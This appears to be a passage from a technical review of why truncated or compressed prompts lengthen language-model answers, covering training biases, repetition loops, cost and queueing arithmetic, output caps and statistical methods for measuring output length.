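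These studies measured answers to ordinary questions, so applying their results to damaged prompts requires assuming that a model that has learned to write long wrong answers will also do so when damage to the prompt makes a wrong answer likely. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the division by length and one without, and compare their output expansion ratios. A 5 percent increase in the length of wrong answers is far smaller than a 56-fold increase, so the bias would have to be much stronger on damaged prompts to explain Johnson's figures.

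### How repetition feeds itself

A model can also run on because it gets stuck repeating itself. Once it has written the same sentence several times, that text makes another repetition more likely and stopping less likely.

Repetition can make an answer much longer. If a model repeats a ten-token sentence with probability p each time, it adds p/(1 − p) repetitions on average, which is one extra sentence at p = 0.5. If repetition raises p to 0.99, the average rises to 99 extra sentences, or 990 tokens, which nearly fills the 1,024-token limit in Johnson's experiments.

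Researchers have studied such loops since the early days of language models, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The loops became less severe with larger models and better training data, but returned with reasoning models, whose training texts are full of backtracking and restatement. The team gave reasoning models problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

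Loops were most common when the models always chose the most likely token. With that setting, the smallest distilled DeepSeek-R1 model looped in 76 percent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B, the model that supplied its training examples, looped in 4 percent. Harder problems caused more loops. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the rate was 51 percent on the hardest third of the problems and 13 percent on the easiest third.

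Pipis and colleagues suggest that loops start when the next useful step is hard to identify but a useless one is easy. They illustrate this with a small model that must find which of five branches leads to a goal. Its training examples move towards the goal 70 percent of the time and go back to the start 30 percent of the time. A model that can't tell which branch is right spreads the 70 percent over all five, giving each 14 percent. Going back still has 30 percent, so a model that always takes the most likely step keeps returning to the start. The model they trained reached the goal only 5.5 percent of the time when it chose steps this way, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time.

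A truncated prompt could create the same imbalance. Thousands of different programs would fit "Write a Python function to solve this task", so each gets little probability. Restating the request or adding another general template is compatible with all of them, so it could get more. The experiment did not include truncated prompts, so this is only an analogy.

In the same artificial task, very little repetition in the training data made loops hard to escape. When one training example in a thousand consisted of endless returns to the start, the model's probability of returning rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Pipis and colleagues later corrected a technical error in these artificial experiments. The correction changed some details, but they report that their main conclusions still hold.

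More randomness breaks many loops but doesn't fix the underlying problem. In a version of the task whose training examples included some wrong turns, the model's paths averaged 67 steps at a high randomness setting, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

### Loop rates in DeepSeek-Chat and other models

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division, logical paradoxes and moving discs between pegs. They distinguish repeated digits from repeated statements. These are some of the shares of responses that looped:

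| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench, all loops | LoopBench, repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.7% | 62.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 0% | 30.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (reasoning) | 3.3% | 12.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

Repeated statements were rare in models without reasoning training. When they did occur, the model had usually got stuck and started a run of sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait". These sentences first made the same point in different words, and later the model repeated them exactly. The self-doubt loops that Fan and colleagues observed on questions with missing premises resemble the early stage. Once exact repetition began, the model became almost certain of each next token and attended mainly to the start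 of the text and the most recent part, which was by then repetitive.

DeepSeek-Chat's low rates of looping are evidence against loops as the main reason for its long answers to truncated prompts, but they don't rule loops out. Duan and colleagues used intact tasks and the service's default settings, whereas Johnson always had the models choose the most likely token, the setting at which Pipis and colleagues found the most loops. The model offered as "DeepSeek-Chat" may also have changed between the two studies.

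Johnson's description suggests that the answers were not loops, since he mentions template code and explanations but not repetition. Searching the saved answers for repeated sequences would settle this. The search would need a lower threshold than the one for reasoning models, because 30 tokens repeated 20 times can take up 600 of the 1,024 tokens available. For ordinary models, whose responses are shorter, Pipis and colleagues required only ten repetitions.

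### Conjectures about DeepSeek

Johnson offers three conjectures about why DeepSeek-Chat reacted so much more strongly to truncation than the other two models. They concern its training with GRPO, its division into "experts" and its compressed attention memory. He stresses that he hasn't tested them.

He suggests that GRPO lacks the explicit brevity penalties of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method that he lists as the one used for GPT-4o-mini. But PPO's formula has no term that penalises length. It sums the contributions of an answer's tokens and limits how far a single update can change the model. Developers can add a length penalty to the reward with either method. They often also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this limits shifts toward both longer and shorter answers, and standard GRPO includes it too.

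PPO may share GRPO's bias in practice. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by the length of the answer, although the published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from earlier stages of training, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

The weak penalty on long wrong answers would be a better basis for the GRPO conjecture than a missing brevity penalty. But DeepSeek-Chat gave the shortest answers of the three models on whole MBPP and HumanEval prompts, so if training made its answers longer, the effect would have to appear mainly when the prompt is damaged.

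Johnson's second conjecture is that a compressed prompt might activate the wrong experts in DeepSeek's model, which is a mixture of experts and sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. This is hard to reconcile with truncation, because in a model that reads from left to right, the processing of a token depends only on the tokens before it. The first nine tokens of a whole prompt should therefore go to the same experts as those nine tokens on their own. Deleting words from the middle of a prompt could change the routing, but this experiment cut words from the end. Johnson also describes Mistral-Large as a mixture of experts, and its answers to MBPP prompts grew 4.7-fold, compared with 56-fold for DeepSeek's model.

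The third conjecture is about memory. While writing, a model stores a record of each earlier token to refer back to. Johnson says DeepSeek's design makes these records 93 percent smaller, and he suggests that a shortened prompt is in effect compressed twice. However, the design compresses each token's record separately, so cutting the prompt leaves fewer records without making the remaining ones less precise.

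DeepSeek's answers to truncated HumanEval prompts grew only 5.2-fold with both design features also present, so those features alone can't explain why the increase was eleven times as large on MBPP.

Johnson says that testing his conjectures would require access to the internals of proprietary models. That isn't entirely true for DeepSeek, which has released the weights of several models, and Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base themselves. With a released chat model, a researcher could record which experts process each token in whole and truncated prompts and compare the results.

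### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations allow for longer answers, so average length alone can't distinguish them. They differ in which damage should matter most, what the extra text should contain and what should eliminate it. The table lists the lost task and the lost order separately, and includes uncertainty for comparison.

| Explanation | When answers should grow most | What the extra text should contain | What should shorten it |
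|---|---|---|---|
| Lost order to be brief | When the order is gone, even if the task remains | Ordinary explanations and examples around a relevant answer | Restoring the order alone |
| Lost task | When the task is gone, even if the order remains | General templates or guesses at the task | Restoring the task alone |
| Reward model that favours length | On whole and damaged prompts alike, unless unclear prompts strengthen the bias | Added detail in correct and wrong answers | Retraining with a reward that ignores length |
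| GRPO's division by length | On prompts where the model fails | Long wrong answers, with correct ones no longer than usual | Retraining without the division |
| Repetition loops | When the next step is hard to identify and the model always picks the likeliest token | The same digits or statements again and again, usually up to the cap | More randomness, or stopping the model when repetition starts |
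| Uncertainty | When damage removes facts that the answer needs | Hedges, alternatives and restatements of the question | Restoring the facts, or lowering uncertainty directly with the prompt unchanged |
| DeepSeek's expert routing | When damage changes which experts process the text | Off-topic material | Restoring the usual routing with the prompt unchanged |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention memory | In models with this design, but not in otherwise identical ones without it | Answers that overlook parts of the prompt that survived | Using uncompressed records in an otherwise identical model |

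## What longer answers cost in money, delay and failed requests

Longer answers cost more and take longer to generate. Providers charge several times as much for an output token as for an input token, so a small increase in output can cancel the savings from a large cut in the prompt.

### The break-even expansion

Let I be the number of tokens in the whole prompt and O the number in its answer, including any hidden reasoning. Let k be the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. If an input token costs 1 unit, the whole request costs

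I + kO.

Compression keeps rI of the input tokens and multiplies the output by the output expansion ratio, e. The compressed request therefore costs

rI + keO.

The two costs are equal when

e = 1 + (1 − r)I / (kO).

This value is the break-even expansion. If the answer grows by more than this, compression costs more than it saves. Removing k input tokens saves enough to pay for one extra output token.

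Johnson and Lee consider a prompt half as long as its answer (I/O = 0.5) that is cut in half (r = 0.5), with output tokens priced at five times input tokens (k = 5). The break-even expansion is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5/5 = 1.05, so a 5 percent longer answer uses up the whole saving. The break-even expansion was even lower in their production trial, where whole instructions averaged 107 input tokens and 916 output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in January 2026. At those prices, halving the prompt removes 53.5 input tokens, which pays for 10.7 output tokens, so the break-even expansion is about 1.012.

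Cutting the prompt can still save money when the document is long and the answer is short. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, if a 20,000-token document produces a 200-token answer, halving the document saves money unless the answer grows at least 11-fold, to 2,200 tokens. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) reports that truncation added 777 tokens to DeepSeek-Chat's average answer. With that many extra tokens, the cost of the long-document request would still fall from 6.3 cents to about 4.5.

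The price ratio varies between models. Adeyemi gives a typical range of 4 to 8, which changes the three results as follows:

| Case, with half the prompt removed | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt half as long as the answer | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Production trial (107 in, 916 out) | 1.015 | 1.012 | 1.007 |
| Long document (20,000 in, 200 out) | 13.5 | 11 | 7.25 |

Providers change their prices often, so anyone using the formula should take k from the current price list. Counting only the text that compression can shorten also helps. In the trial, prompts cut to r = 0.5 averaged 61 tokens rather than 53.5, probably because the input included the system prompt, which nobody compressed.

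### Where the trial's savings came from

At r = 0.5, the average cost in the production trial fell by 27.9 percent, almost entirely because the answers were shorter. Over a million requests, the shorter answers would save $3,780 and the shorter prompts $138. The full prompts accounted for only 2.3 percent of the original cost, so deleting them completely could not have saved more than that unless the answers also changed.

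At r = 0.2, the prompts lost 67 tokens, which saved enough to pay for about 13 more output tokens, or a 1.5 percent longer answer. The answers were 30 tokens longer on average, and the cost rose by 1.8 percent. But the trial's confidence interval is far too wide to show whether the cut truly raises or lowers the cost. When Johnson and Lee count all 1,199 submissions, including the failed ones, the same cut costs 5.6 percent less than sending whole instructions.

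In the pilot, setting r = 0.5 removed 18 input tokens, which cost as much as 3.6 output tokens, and the answers were 4 tokens longer. Johnson and Lee describe this as a small saving, but their averages give a loss equal to the price of 0.4 output tokens.

Cheaper requests can also raise the cost of each correct answer if more of the answers are wrong. Suppose the model answers 90 percent of questions correctly from the whole 20,000-token document. At 6.3 cents a request, each correct answer costs 7 cents. The compressed version costs 4.5 cents a request, so it needs to be right about 64 percent of the time to match that, assuming a wrong answer costs nothing beyond its tokens.

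### Time per token

A model processes the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel, but it has to finish each output token before starting the next. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, timed a small Llama 2 model on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 12.18 |
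| 512 | 512 | 13.19 |
| 128 | 128 | 2.91 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 23.47 |

On this machine, increasing the input from 64 to 512 tokens added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, while increasing the output from 128 to 1,024 tokens added about 23 milliseconds per token. Removing ten input tokens therefore saved about as much time as one extra output token added. Both the model and the hardware are old, and newer systems are faster.

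The pilot for the production trial provides a more recent estimate for a commercial model. Response time was about 1.4 seconds plus 19 milliseconds per output token, based on a straight line fitted to the averages of the pilot's six arms. This estimate is rough because each average covers only five requests. At that speed, 777 extra tokens would take about 15 seconds.

A person can start reading while the model is still writing, but a program usually needs the complete answer. Delays also add up when each call has to wait for the one before it. Johnson and Lee say that one job in a system of several AI agents can involve 5 to 20 calls in sequence. If 20 calls each produced 100 extra tokens, the job would take 38 seconds longer.

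### How one long answer delays other people

Long answers can also delay people whose own prompts are intact. The simplest case is a server that handles one request at a time in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before the server starts on a request:

average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[S])).

Here λ is the number of requests per second, E[S] is the average time taken to serve a request, and E[S²] is the average of the squares of those times. The server is busy for a fraction λ × E[S] of the time, so the term in the inner brackets is the fraction of time it is idle.

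If a server receives 0.4 requests per second and each takes 1 second to serve, the average wait is 0.4 × 1/(2 × 0.6), or 0.33 seconds. If 5 percent of the requests instead take 20 seconds and the rest still take 1, the average service time rises to 1.95 seconds, the average squared service time rises to 20.95, and the server is idle only 22 percent of the time. The average wait becomes 0.4 × 20.95/(2 × 0.22), or about 19 seconds.

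Most of that increase comes from the variation in length. If every request took 1.95 seconds, the server would be just as busy, but the average wait would be only 3.5 seconds. Because the request times are squared, a 20-second request counts 400 times as much as a 1-second one. If the share of 20-second requests rose from 5 to about 8 percent, work would arrive faster than the server could finish it, and the queue would keep growing.

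### Batches and slots

Commercial services normally process many requests together in a batch, which uses the hardware better than handling them one at a time. In older systems, every request in a batch had to wait for the longest answer to finish. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) describes *continuous batching*, which replaces each request with a new one as soon as it finishes, so a long answer takes up only its own slot.

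This makes the 19-second wait far too pessimistic for a large service, but long answers still use up capacity. In the same example, the 5 percent of requests that take 20 seconds would occupy 51 percent of slot time. Long answers also use memory, because the server keeps a record of every token in a conversation until the answer is complete. Yang and colleagues calculate that their A100 could hold at most 49 requests of 1,280 tokens each.

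When all the slots are full, new requests queue. According to *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), most services take them in order of arrival, so short requests can get stuck behind long ones.

### Predicting length to shorten the queue

A server could reduce the average wait by taking the shortest requests first, but an answer's exact length isn't known until the model has written it. Even the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths when the model samples tokens at random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a test with 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For an average prompt, the 99th-percentile length was almost 11 times the median.

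The paper attributes these long tails to some answers being less likely to stop than others. Suppose each answer has its own fixed probability of stopping at each step, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that an answer exceeds n tokens is then 1/(n + 1), so one answer in a thousand runs past 999 tokens. If every answer had a 5 percent chance of stopping at each step, practically none would get that far. The paper proves a more general version of this result. If damaged prompts made very low stopping probabilities more common, they could therefore cause long queues without changing the length of the typical answer.

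The paper's scheduler allows for this by adding a penalty for risk to each request's expected length. The penalty is the average length of the request's longest 10% of answers, multiplied by a number between 0.1 and 0.5 that is larger when the queue is long. Requests with the lowest scores go first. Suppose one request always produces 300 tokens, while another produces 100 tokens nine times out of ten and 2,000 otherwise. The second has the lower average, at 290 tokens, but with the smallest penalty it scores 490 and the first scores 330, so the predictable request goes first. In tests, this method cut the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best alternative. The scheduler also lowers a request's score as it waits, so that long requests don't wait forever.

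*OUTLETS* (2026) also reports that scheduling by predicted length reduced the worst delays for short requests. But Yan, Zhong and Li (2026), in *LEAP*, found that several predictors trained on one kind of request became much worse at ranking another. Their system estimates the answer's length from the model's internal state after it has read the prompt, then corrects itself using the lengths of finished answers. When the kind of request changed substantially, these corrections improved its ranking score by 64.7 percent. Delay per token was 15.9 to 40.8 percent lower than with the other predictors they tested.

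Damaged prompts could also mislead a length predictor trained only on whole ones, which might predict a short answer when the model writes a thousand tokens. There seems to be no published test of this. Better scheduling wouldn't reduce the bill, because the model would still generate all the tokens. Customers of a hosted model also can't usually choose how the provider orders its queue.

### Cut-off answers and retries

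An answer that reaches the output cap can be expensive and still useless. If the model works through a problem and gives its result on the last line, the cap removes the part the user wanted. If a program expects JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, a missing bracket makes the whole answer invalid. Suppose the model is writing the price 149 when it reaches the cap:

`{"item": "lamp", "price": 14`

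A strict program will reject this. A more lenient one might add the missing bracket and record a price of 14, which is worse because nobody sees an error. The program should therefore check whether the provider has labelled the answer as cut off before trying to read it.

Many programs resend a request when it fails. Johnson and Lee's software retried failed calls up to three times. If a program used the same rule for cut-off answers, a damaged prompt could use up the full output allowance four times. With Johnson's cap of 1,024 tokens, that is 4,096 output tokens for a question that normally needs about 21.

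Retries help more when the attempts differ. If each attempt independently had a 74 percent chance of reaching the cap, the program would make 2.7 attempts on average, and 30 percent of requests would still fail after the fourth. But if the model always picks the most likely token, it will give nearly the same answer each time, and all four attempts will probably fail.

Retries also lengthen the queue. In the single-server example, suppose the 20-second requests are answers that reached the cap, and the program retries each of them once with the same result. The server would then receive 1.18 seconds of work every second, so it would never catch up.

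Retrying with the original prompt makes more sense, if the system still has it. In the long-document case, compression roughly halves the cost if the answers don't get longer, so even with these retries it saves money as long as fewer than about 48 percent of requests need one. With the production trial's average lengths, the limit is just over 1 percent.

### What an output cap can fix

A cap limits the cost and time of a single attempt. Because long requests slow the queue so much, even a generous cap can greatly shorten other users' waits. In the single-server example, stopping the 20-second requests after 10 seconds would cut the average wait from 19 seconds to 2.8 seconds.

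Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations where answer lengths varied widely around a median of about 1,100 tokens. Lowering the cap from 3,000 to 1,600 tokens cut the average wait by 59 percent, to 23 seconds. By their own figures, about 29 percent of answers would have reached the lower cap, though they describe it as limiting a small fraction of requests. They also treat a cut-off answer as useful in proportion to how much of it remains. That may be reasonable for an essay, but half a JSON record is usually useless.

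A single cap for every task is a blunt tool. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, set a separate reasoning budget for each type of question. They assume that accuracy rises with the number of reasoning tokens, ℓ, but more and more slowly:

accuracy = A × (1 − e^(−bℓ)) + D.

D is the accuracy without any reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add to it, and b sets how quickly accuracy rises with more reasoning. The best budget balances that gain against the delay for everyone in the queue. If a prompt has lost a fact needed for the answer, A is close to zero and nearly all the reasoning is wasted. The best budget would then be very small, but the server would first have to recognise that the fact was missing.

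A cap on answer length can make a wrong answer to a truncated prompt cheaper, but the answer will still be wrong because the cap can't recover the lost information. A low cap can also ruin answers to intact prompts, especially those from reasoning models.

### What length alarms miss

An alarm can show when answers get longer after a change to the prompts. Johnson and Lee suggest one that goes off when average output rises more than 5 percent above normal. That is too late for their own workload, where halving the prompt no longer saves money once answers are 1.2 percent longer.

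An alarm with a tighter threshold would need a lot of data. The trial's results imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 900 tokens. An operator would therefore need to average about 1,500 requests to distinguish a 5 percent rise from chance with reasonable confidence, and nearly 30,000 for a 1.2 percent rise.

Johnson suggests watching the 95th percentile instead, the length that only 5 percent of answers exceed. This works well if many answers are getting longer, but it can miss a change that affects only a few. If all answers are normally about the same length and 4 percent become 20 times as long, the 95th percentile hardly moves, while the average rises by 76 percent. Watching both, along with the share of answers that reach the cap, is safer.

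These alarms detect a pattern only after the customer has paid for it. They also miss short wrong answers, such as most of those GPT-4o-mini gave to truncated prompts in Johnson's energy preprint. Length alarms are more useful against planted tasks, which accuracy checks can miss.

### Checking the prompt first

A program can prevent the extra expense, delay and failed requests by checking each prompt before sending it. It can confirm that the document has been inserted, that there is text after "Task:", and that the final marker is still there. It can also reject a prompt that is far shorter than usual for its template. These checks take very little computation and would catch the extreme truncation in Johnson's Python example.

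The longest answers in Johnson and Lee's study suggest that a program could also check prompts for references to missing text or for a list that starts at item 3.

Simple checks can't detect a missing premise. Detecting one requires a model that can process the prompt's meaning, which adds some cost and delay to every request, including those with intact prompts.

### Measured and estimated energy

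Cutting tokens doesn't reduce energy use proportionally. Johnson reports tests of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a consumer graphics card whose power draw was recorded ten times a second. The 600 trials covered five tasks at four levels of compression, with 30 repetitions of each combination. Between the full prompts and the shortest ones, total tokens fell by 17.4 percent, but energy use fell by only 4.8 percent.

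A likely reason is that reading a prompt takes much less energy per token than writing an answer, so each input token removed saves little energy. The measurements cover one very small model, so they don't show how much energy a large commercial model would save or waste.

Johnson's much larger energy figures for commercial models are estimates. Customers can't measure the power a provider's computers use, so he calculated it from token counts, using a formula that gives each output token about four times the weight of an input token. When he checked the formula against measurements on open models, it was off by 35 to 40 percent on average.

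Johnson estimates that energy use rises by 2,140 percent for DeepSeek-Chat at r = 0.3. His formula mostly converts the reported 38-fold increase in output into joules, so the estimate isn't separate evidence of a problem. For a 120-token prompt, the average he gives for MBPP, the formula gives an increase of about 1,480 percent rather than 2,140 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, he estimates that energy use falls by 26 percent at r = 0.5 and rises by 22 percent at r = 0.3.

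The absolute values are even less reliable. Johnson's stated constants imply that a request with 120 input tokens and 20 output tokens would use about 36 joules, even on a model with only a billion parameters. His table lists 0.0066 joules for GPT-4o-mini, less than one five-thousandth as much. The units may explain much of the gap, because *Compression Method Matters* uses the same constant of 0.15 per input token but in millijoules.

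## How to measure changes in output length

The published experiments are hard to compare because each has a different design weakness. Johnson and Lee gave each instruction to only one arm, Adeyemi lowered the output cap as the damage increased, and Johnson reported averages for answers that had mostly reached the cap. A test that avoids these problems needs about as many calls as Johnson's follow-up and would cost less than $50 for one model.

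### A test protocol

1. Collect about 200 items with answers that a program or person can check. They should resemble the prompts the model will receive in use, and the task should come early in some and late in others.
2. Run every item both intact and damaged, so that each item serves as its own comparison.
3. Damage each item in several ways and to several degrees. For example, cut off the end, cut off the beginning, delete random words and apply a learned compressor, each at r = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Missing premises, typos and irrelevant text need their own scales of severity.
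4. Add a control version with a trivial change, such as an extra line break.
5. Send every version once with an order to be brief and once without. Attach the order after damaging the text, so that the damage can't remove it.
6. Keep the model version, system prompt, output cap and decoding settings the same throughout. Use a dated version name where the provider offers one, and set the cap far above the longest normal answer.
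7. Send the requests in random order, so that changes to the service affect all conditions alike.
8. For every answer, record the visible tokens, the reasoning tokens, the reason the answer ended and whether it was correct.

With the four kinds of deletion in step 3, each item has 14 versions. Sending each version with and without the order takes 28 calls per item, or 5,600 for 200 items. If prompts average 100 tokens and answers 500, the test costs about $44 at the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices in the production trial.

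Johnson and Lee could have sent 200 instructions to all six arms, which would have used about the same number of calls as their trial and given a more precise result. They note that running every instruction in every arm would need six times as many calls, but that is true only if they kept all 1,199 instructions. If the lengths of the intact and damaged answers to the same instruction have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, pairing them multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45. This would reduce the trial's standard error from about 167 tokens to about 75.

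The control is needed because models can react to changes that remove no information. *AllSummedUp* (2025), a French paper on evaluating summaries, cites a finding by Salinas and Morstatter that an extra space or line break can radically change a model's output. If an extra line break lengthens answers as much as deleting ten words does, the deletion result is weak evidence that the missing information caused the longer answers.

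Leaving reasoning tokens out of a length count can reverse a result. Adeyemi excluded a ninth model, Kimi-K2.6, because it returned no visible text for 99 to 100 percent of questions when told to answer tersely. Its reasoning had used up the whole output cap. Counting only visible text would give these outputs a length of zero, even though they were as long as the cap allowed.

Marking responses for correctness requires at least four labels: correct, wrong, unrecognised, and a request for missing information. Adeyemi's marking program counted a response as wrong when it couldn't recognise an answer. In 45 of 80 combinations of model, benchmark and type of test, it found an answer in fewer than 95 percent of responses to whole questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the common-sense questions, it found an answer in only 3.7 percent. A request for missing information also needs its own label because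 it may be the best reply to a damaged prompt.

### Separating a lost order from other damage

The two versions in step 5 show how much of an increase comes from losing an order to be brief. These invented averages give one possible result:

| | Intact text | Damaged text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the order | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 3 |
| Without the order | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 3 |

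If a cut both removes the order and damages the rest of the text, the average answer length rises from 20 tokens to 300, a 15-fold increase. Losing the order accounts for a factor of 5 and the damage for a factor of 3.

In real results, the effects of damage and of a missing order may not be independent. If the damaged text with the order also averaged 20 tokens, damage would lengthen answers only when the order was missing. A company that always kept the order would then see no increase.

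### Why one average misleads

Suppose that five answers have 20 tokens each when the prompts are intact. After the same damage to each prompt, the answers have 20, 20, 25, 30 and 1,000 tokens. The output cap is 1,000 tokens, and three of the five damaged prompts still get correct answers.

| Summary | Intact | Damaged | Damaged ÷ intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 219 | 10.95 |
| Median | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
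| Longest answer | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share reaching the cap | 0% | 20% | – |
| Total tokens | 100 | 1,095 | 10.95 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 20 | 365 | 18.25 |

The ratio of means is 10.95, although two answers didn't change in length, two grew slightly and one grew 50-fold. The ratio of medians, 1.25, describes the typical answer better but leaves out nearly all of the added cost. The mean is still useful because the bill depends on the total, but it should be reported with the other figures.

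The ratio of means also depends on the cap. If the longest answer would have continued indefinitely, a cap of 200 tokens gives a ratio of 2.95 and a cap of 4,000 gives 40.95. The ratio of medians is 1.25 in both cases.

A useful report would give the median, the 90th and 95th percentiles, the share of answers that reach the cap on output length, and the average number of tokens added. Adeyemi reports that 0.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 7.3 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's reached the cap when the models had to answer in caveman style. The same figure would be valuable for shortened prompts.

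The number of output tokens per correct answer combines length with accuracy. When Adeyemi removed small words from the common-sense questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's average output grew by only 13 percent, but its score fell from 52.3 to 20.4 percent. This number therefore nearly tripled, from about 326 to 943. The marking program probably missed some correct answers, which would make both figures too high.

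Detecting rare long answers requires a large sample. If none of 50 answers reaches the length cap, the true share that do could still be as high as about 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If none of 300 does, that upper bound falls to about 1 percent. If 6 percent of answers ran to 1,000 tokens, they would raise an average of 20 tokens to 79, so a test of 50 answers could miss a roughly fourfold increase.

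Johnson and Lee planned to check their results with trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest 5 percent of values. In the r = 0.2 arm, this would remove only three of the 12 answers longer than 1,200 tokens. Trimmed means are also unsuitable for estimating cost, because the customer still pays for the answers they leave out.

Some of these figures wouldn't require a new experiment. Adeyemi says the project's public records contain the token counts, extracted answer and correct answer for each response. A researcher could use these records to calculate medians and percentiles for all eight models, although the falling cap would still distort the results at deeper levels of compression.

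### Margins of error and repeated runs

The bootstrap is a way to estimate the uncertainty of a ratio by resampling the data. For paired prompts, it works as follows:

1. From the n prompts tested, draw n at random, allowing the same prompt to come up more than once.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all its answers, both intact and damaged.
3. Calculate the ratio from these answers.
4. Repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, then report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the ratios.

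The five prompts in the example are too few to estimate either the ratio of means or the ratio of medians reliably. About a third of the resamples omit the 1,000-token answer, while others include it three times. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of means runs from about 1.05 to 30.5. The interval for the ratio of medians is even wider, from 1 to 50, because the long answer is sometimes the middle value.

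Resampling should draw whole prompts rather than single answers. At temperature zero, when a model picks the most likely token each time, a second run mostly repeats the first. Three copies of the same answer give no more information about how the model responds to other prompts than one copy does, but treating them as separate observations would make the confidence interval narrower by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

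If each of n prompts has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the effective number of observations is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For 50 prompts with three runs each, the effective sample size is 150 if runs of the same prompt are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), about 54 if ρ = 0.9, and 50 if the runs are identical (ρ = 1). It is therefore usually better to spend extra calls on new prompts than on more runs of the same ones.

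Damage can also make different prompts identical, as in Johnson's shortest Python fragments. Identical fragments should then count as one prompt in the resampling.

Repeats are still useful for checking how stable a model is. *AllSummedUp* cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which repeated runs with the same settings gave different answers. In Johnson's table, 12 of the 36 pass rates are odd numbers. With 50 prompts and identical repeats, every rate would be a multiple of 2 percent, so if the printed rates are right, some of his repeats must have given different results.

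Some models don't let users set the temperature to zero. For those models, including the GPT-5 variants, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* used the provider's default temperature. Running each prompt several times on such models helps separate the effect of damage from ordinary variation between runs.

### Answers that reach the cap

The measured length of an answer that stops at the cap is only a minimum, and statisticians call such a measurement censored.

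Suppose that eight of ten answers stop naturally after an average of 100 tokens and the other two are cut off at a cap of 1,000. Leaving out the two long answers gives an average of 100 tokens, which is too low. Counting them as 1,000 tokens each gives an average of 280, but the true average could be higher because both answers might have continued past the cap.

Estimating the average full length requires an assumption about the missing text. If the chance of stopping is the same after every token, its best estimate is the number of natural stops divided by the number of tokens written. Here that is 8/2,800, or about 0.29 percent, which implies an average length of 350 tokens. But at that rate, only about 6 percent of answers should reach 1,000 tokens, and 20 percent did. The chance of stopping evidently falls as these answers get longer, so the true average may be well above 350.

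A Tobit model instead assumes that the full lengths follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. It uses the exact length of each finished answer, but for a capped answer it uses only the fact that the length was at least 1,000. It then estimates the mean and spread that make all the observations most likely.

Survival methods come from medical research, where a study may end while some patients are still alive. Here, the end of an answer takes the place of a patient's death. At each length, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the probability of stopping from the share of still-running answers that end there. Comparing the Kaplan–Meier curves for intact and damaged prompts can show whether damage makes all answers a little longer or makes a few much longer and leaves most unchanged.

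The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it can't estimate anything beyond the highest cap. It can find the median if more than half the answers finish. For Johnson's shortest MBPP prompts, 74 percent of DeepSeek-Chat's answers reached the cap, so we know only that the median was at least 1,024 tokens.

### The 100-fold extrapolation

Johnson reports using Tobit regression to estimate how long the capped answers would have been. He concludes that the MBPP average could exceed 2,000 tokens without the cap and that the true increase might be 100-fold or more. He bases this on a formula for the average length of answers that finish below the cap:

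μ + σ × φ(α)/Φ(α), where α = (cap − μ)/σ.

Here μ is the average length without a cap and σ is the standard deviation. Φ(α) is the share of answers that finish before the cap, and φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α.

The plus sign should be a minus:

μ − σ × φ(α)/Φ(α).

Leaving out the longest answers must lower the average, but Johnson's version of the formula raises it. The error can be large. In his energy preprint, DeepSeek-Chat's answers averaged 798 tokens, and 74 percent reached the 1,024-token cap. A normal distribution that matches both figures has a μ of about 1,950 and a σ of about 1,440. With a minus sign, the formula correctly gives an average of about 156 tokens for the finished answers. Johnson's plus sign gives about 3,740, even though all of those answers stopped before the cap.

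The second mistake is that the formula, even with the correct sign, gives the average length of only the finished answers. The average length without a cap is μ, which the researcher has to estimate from all the answers together.

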